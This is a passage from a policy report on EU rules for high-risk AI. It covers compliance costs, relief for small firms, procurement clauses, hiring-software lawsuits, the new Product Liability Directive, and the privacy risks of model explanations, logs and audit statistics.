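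A company without a quality management system would also need to set one up, which the study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. A large company can spread that cost over many products, but a start-up with one hiring tool can't.

People drew very different conclusions from these figures. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system would spend €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on checking compliance, partly because it expected companies to do some of the work anyway. It estimated that deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000, about the cost of the most expensive quality management system with a year's maintenance.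 Members of the CEPS team objected that many companies already have such a system and that most AI isn't high-risk.

All these estimates predate the final text of the Act and the spread of language models in hiring, and nobody will know the real costs until some time after December 2027. Data on what outside reviews actually cost is scarce. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 to examine Smart Check, about 7% of what the city spent on the project itself.

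### Relief for smaller firms

In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union reduced the burden on smaller providers in several ways besides the simplified technical form:

- Small and medium-sized companies can meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, if they have no partner or linked companies. Previously only the smallest companies could do this.
- Small mid-caps, the next size up, can also scale their quality management to their size.
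- Both groups get priority in any test environment that the AI Office sets up for new systems under its supervision.
- For small mid-caps, as already for smaller firms, the maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

The limits on fines for most breaches of the high-risk duties are €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000, the lower of the two limits, instead of €15 million.

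The amendments require smaller providers to keep the same level of protection. That may be hard with simplified paperwork, because a small provider's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large one's. The Act could have based some of these reliefs on the number of people a system affects rather than on the size of the company.

### What a buyer can obtain by contract

The Houston district had bought a system that it could neither explain nor correct. A bank or employer can avoid this if it negotiates before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. Besides the logs and notice of updates that an auditor needs, the contract should give the buyer:

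- the reasons for an individual score within, say, ten days, since the GDPR normally gives the buyer one month to answer an applicant
- recalculation of a wrong score without a new fee
- permission to show confidential material to courts, regulators and experts who are under a duty of secrecy
- results of the supplier's bias tests for people like the buyer's own applicants
- a right to have an independent expert test the system

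The third item is easy to overlook, but without it a bank might have to breach its contract with the supplier to answer a court honestly.

In 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Private companies can use them too. The clauses won't help an employer with 30 staff if a large vendor refuses to change its standard terms, so smaller buyers may do better to negotiate through a trade association or choose a vendor that already offers these rights. Once the high-risk duties begin, Article 13 will give every deployer some of this information without negotiation.

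### Findings that a court can demand

Companies have some reason to fear that testing their AI systems will create evidence against them, especially in the United States, where each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Some have lawyers commission their bias tests, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results confidential. But a company can still be sued if it does no testing.

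Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies discriminating.

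The case has already revealed facts that no single applicant could have discovered. Workday stated in a court filing that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In July 2025 the judge ordered the company to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features. These disclosures show how widely employers use the software, but not how it ranks people. In January 2026 two job seekers sued the vendor Eightfold AI on a different legal theory, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would entitle applicants to see and dispute them.

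### The new EU rules on defective software

European courts have traditionally given claimants less access to the other side's documents. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, changes that for claims over defective products. It covers software and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, which is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

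Suppose that an app tells a man with diabetes to inject three times the correct dose of insulin, and he ends up in hospital. Under Articles 9 and 10, which the European Union reproduces in its consolidated text, his claim would go like this:

1. He gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the dose and his hospital records.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, for example logs and test reports, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable way.
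3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the app was defective. The manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise.
4. The man must prove his injury and its cause. Once the defect is established, the court presumes the cause if the injury is typical of that kind of defect.

Even if the manufacturer discloses its evidence, the court must presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer with a damaging test report therefore has less to gain by hiding it. Current law clearly favours disclosure here, and confidentiality affects only how the evidence is disclosed.

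Deleted logs could weaken the rule, because a defendant must disclose only evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". The injured man has three years to sue after he learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the company might lawfully have deleted its logs after six months. He might then have to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases, or show that the app lacked logging that safety law required.

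The bigger gap is that financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Ms Moreau therefore can't use it to challenge a refused loan, and Mr Haddad can't use it to challenge the loss of a job.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have given courts similar powers in fault-based claims, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Calls for a new proposal have grown after recent incidents with AI agents, but the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*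 (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Explanations that reveal the model

An explanation can reveal more about a model than a score does. For a linear model, one explanation that lists the effect of each input reveals every weight, whereas someone who sees only scores needs about as many of them as the model has inputs to work out the weights. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues extended this result to simple neural networks and found that such explanations made copying a model much faster.

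Ms Moreau's letter shows how this works. Suppose the bank uses logistic regression with the four facts in the letter, so its model has four weights and a constant. The letter gives three estimates: 9% as things stand, 5.8% with less card debt and 7% without the missed phone bill. A rival could work out the weight of card debt from the difference between the first two, and the weight of the missed bill from the difference between the first and third. It would need letters to two more applicants with different incomes and job histories to work out the other two weights and the constant, apart from rounding errors.

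A bank with a model this simple probably has little worth stealing. If the model had two thousand inputs that interacted in complicated ways, a rival would need a huge number of letters to reconstruct it. The bank could also round its estimates or give only the counterfactual that matters most, as long as the letter is still accurate and complete enough to satisfy the GDPR. Under EU law, the bank can't refuse every explanation on the ground that somebody might learn from it.

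Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has a person's data could work out from the model's behaviour if that person was in the training set. Explanations based on the model's internal gradients leaked significant information about membership, while explanations produced only by varying the inputs and observing the output leaked much less. If a model were trained only on people who had defaulted, learning that someone was in the training set would reveal that they had defaulted.

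Models that justify each decision by citing similar past cases pose a more obvious privacy risk. If a bank showed Ms Moreau the three most similar borrowers, she might recognise a neighbour from his job, income and missed payments. Legally, her explanation can't override his privacy, so the bank should describe the cases in general terms or remove those details.

### Logs against the right to erasure

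A log that lets Mr Haddad challenge his rejection also keeps personal data on the company's server: his application, a recruiter's opinion of him and his score of 52. The GDPR requires the company to collect only the personal data it needs and to delete them once it no longer needs them. People can also ask the company to erase their data.

The right to erasure doesn't apply where a legal duty requires the processing, so the company can keep a log entry for as long as the AI Act requires it to keep its logs. After that, the case for deleting the entry is stronger. The company can keep it longer if it needs it for a legal claim, but the mere possibility of a lawsuit would be a weak reason to keep every application for ten years.

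Mr Haddad can prevent the deletion himself. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, he can require the company to keep data that it no longer needs but he needs for a legal claim. The company may then store the log entry but do little else with it. He has to know that the log exists and ask before the company deletes it, so a rejection letter should state how long the company will keep it.

Courts can also order a company to keep records that people wanted it to delete. In May 2025 a US judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations after that September, but the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. The newspaper needed evidence of what the system had produced, but users who had no part in the dispute lost privacy as a result.

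### Audits against the privacy of the people in the records

The same conflict arises in audits. A market surveillance authority may see personal data in training sets and records when its task requires this, and must delete the data afterwards. Private auditors, researchers and journalists have much less access, especially to data on ethnic origin or health, because Article 4a bars providers from passing such data on for bias tests. In Amsterdam, officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, and this will often be the safest option available.

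Even totals can identify people. Suppose the city reports that a tool wrongly flagged 7 of 40 disabled applicants, then reports 6 of 39 after one woman withdraws her application. Anyone who knows she withdrew can work out that the tool had wrongly flagged her.

The city could add a small random error to each total, a method known as differential privacy. If the error averaged about 2, an auditor's impact ratio comparing 200 invited women with 300 invited men would change by only about 0.01. The same error could change a count of 7 wrongly flagged applicants to 5 or 9, and the rate of wrongful flags to anything from 12.5% to 22.5%. Members of the smallest groups need this protection most because they are easiest to recognise, but it also makes discrimination against them hardest to detect. For these groups, letting an inspector see the exact figures in confidence is more useful than publishing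 a table.
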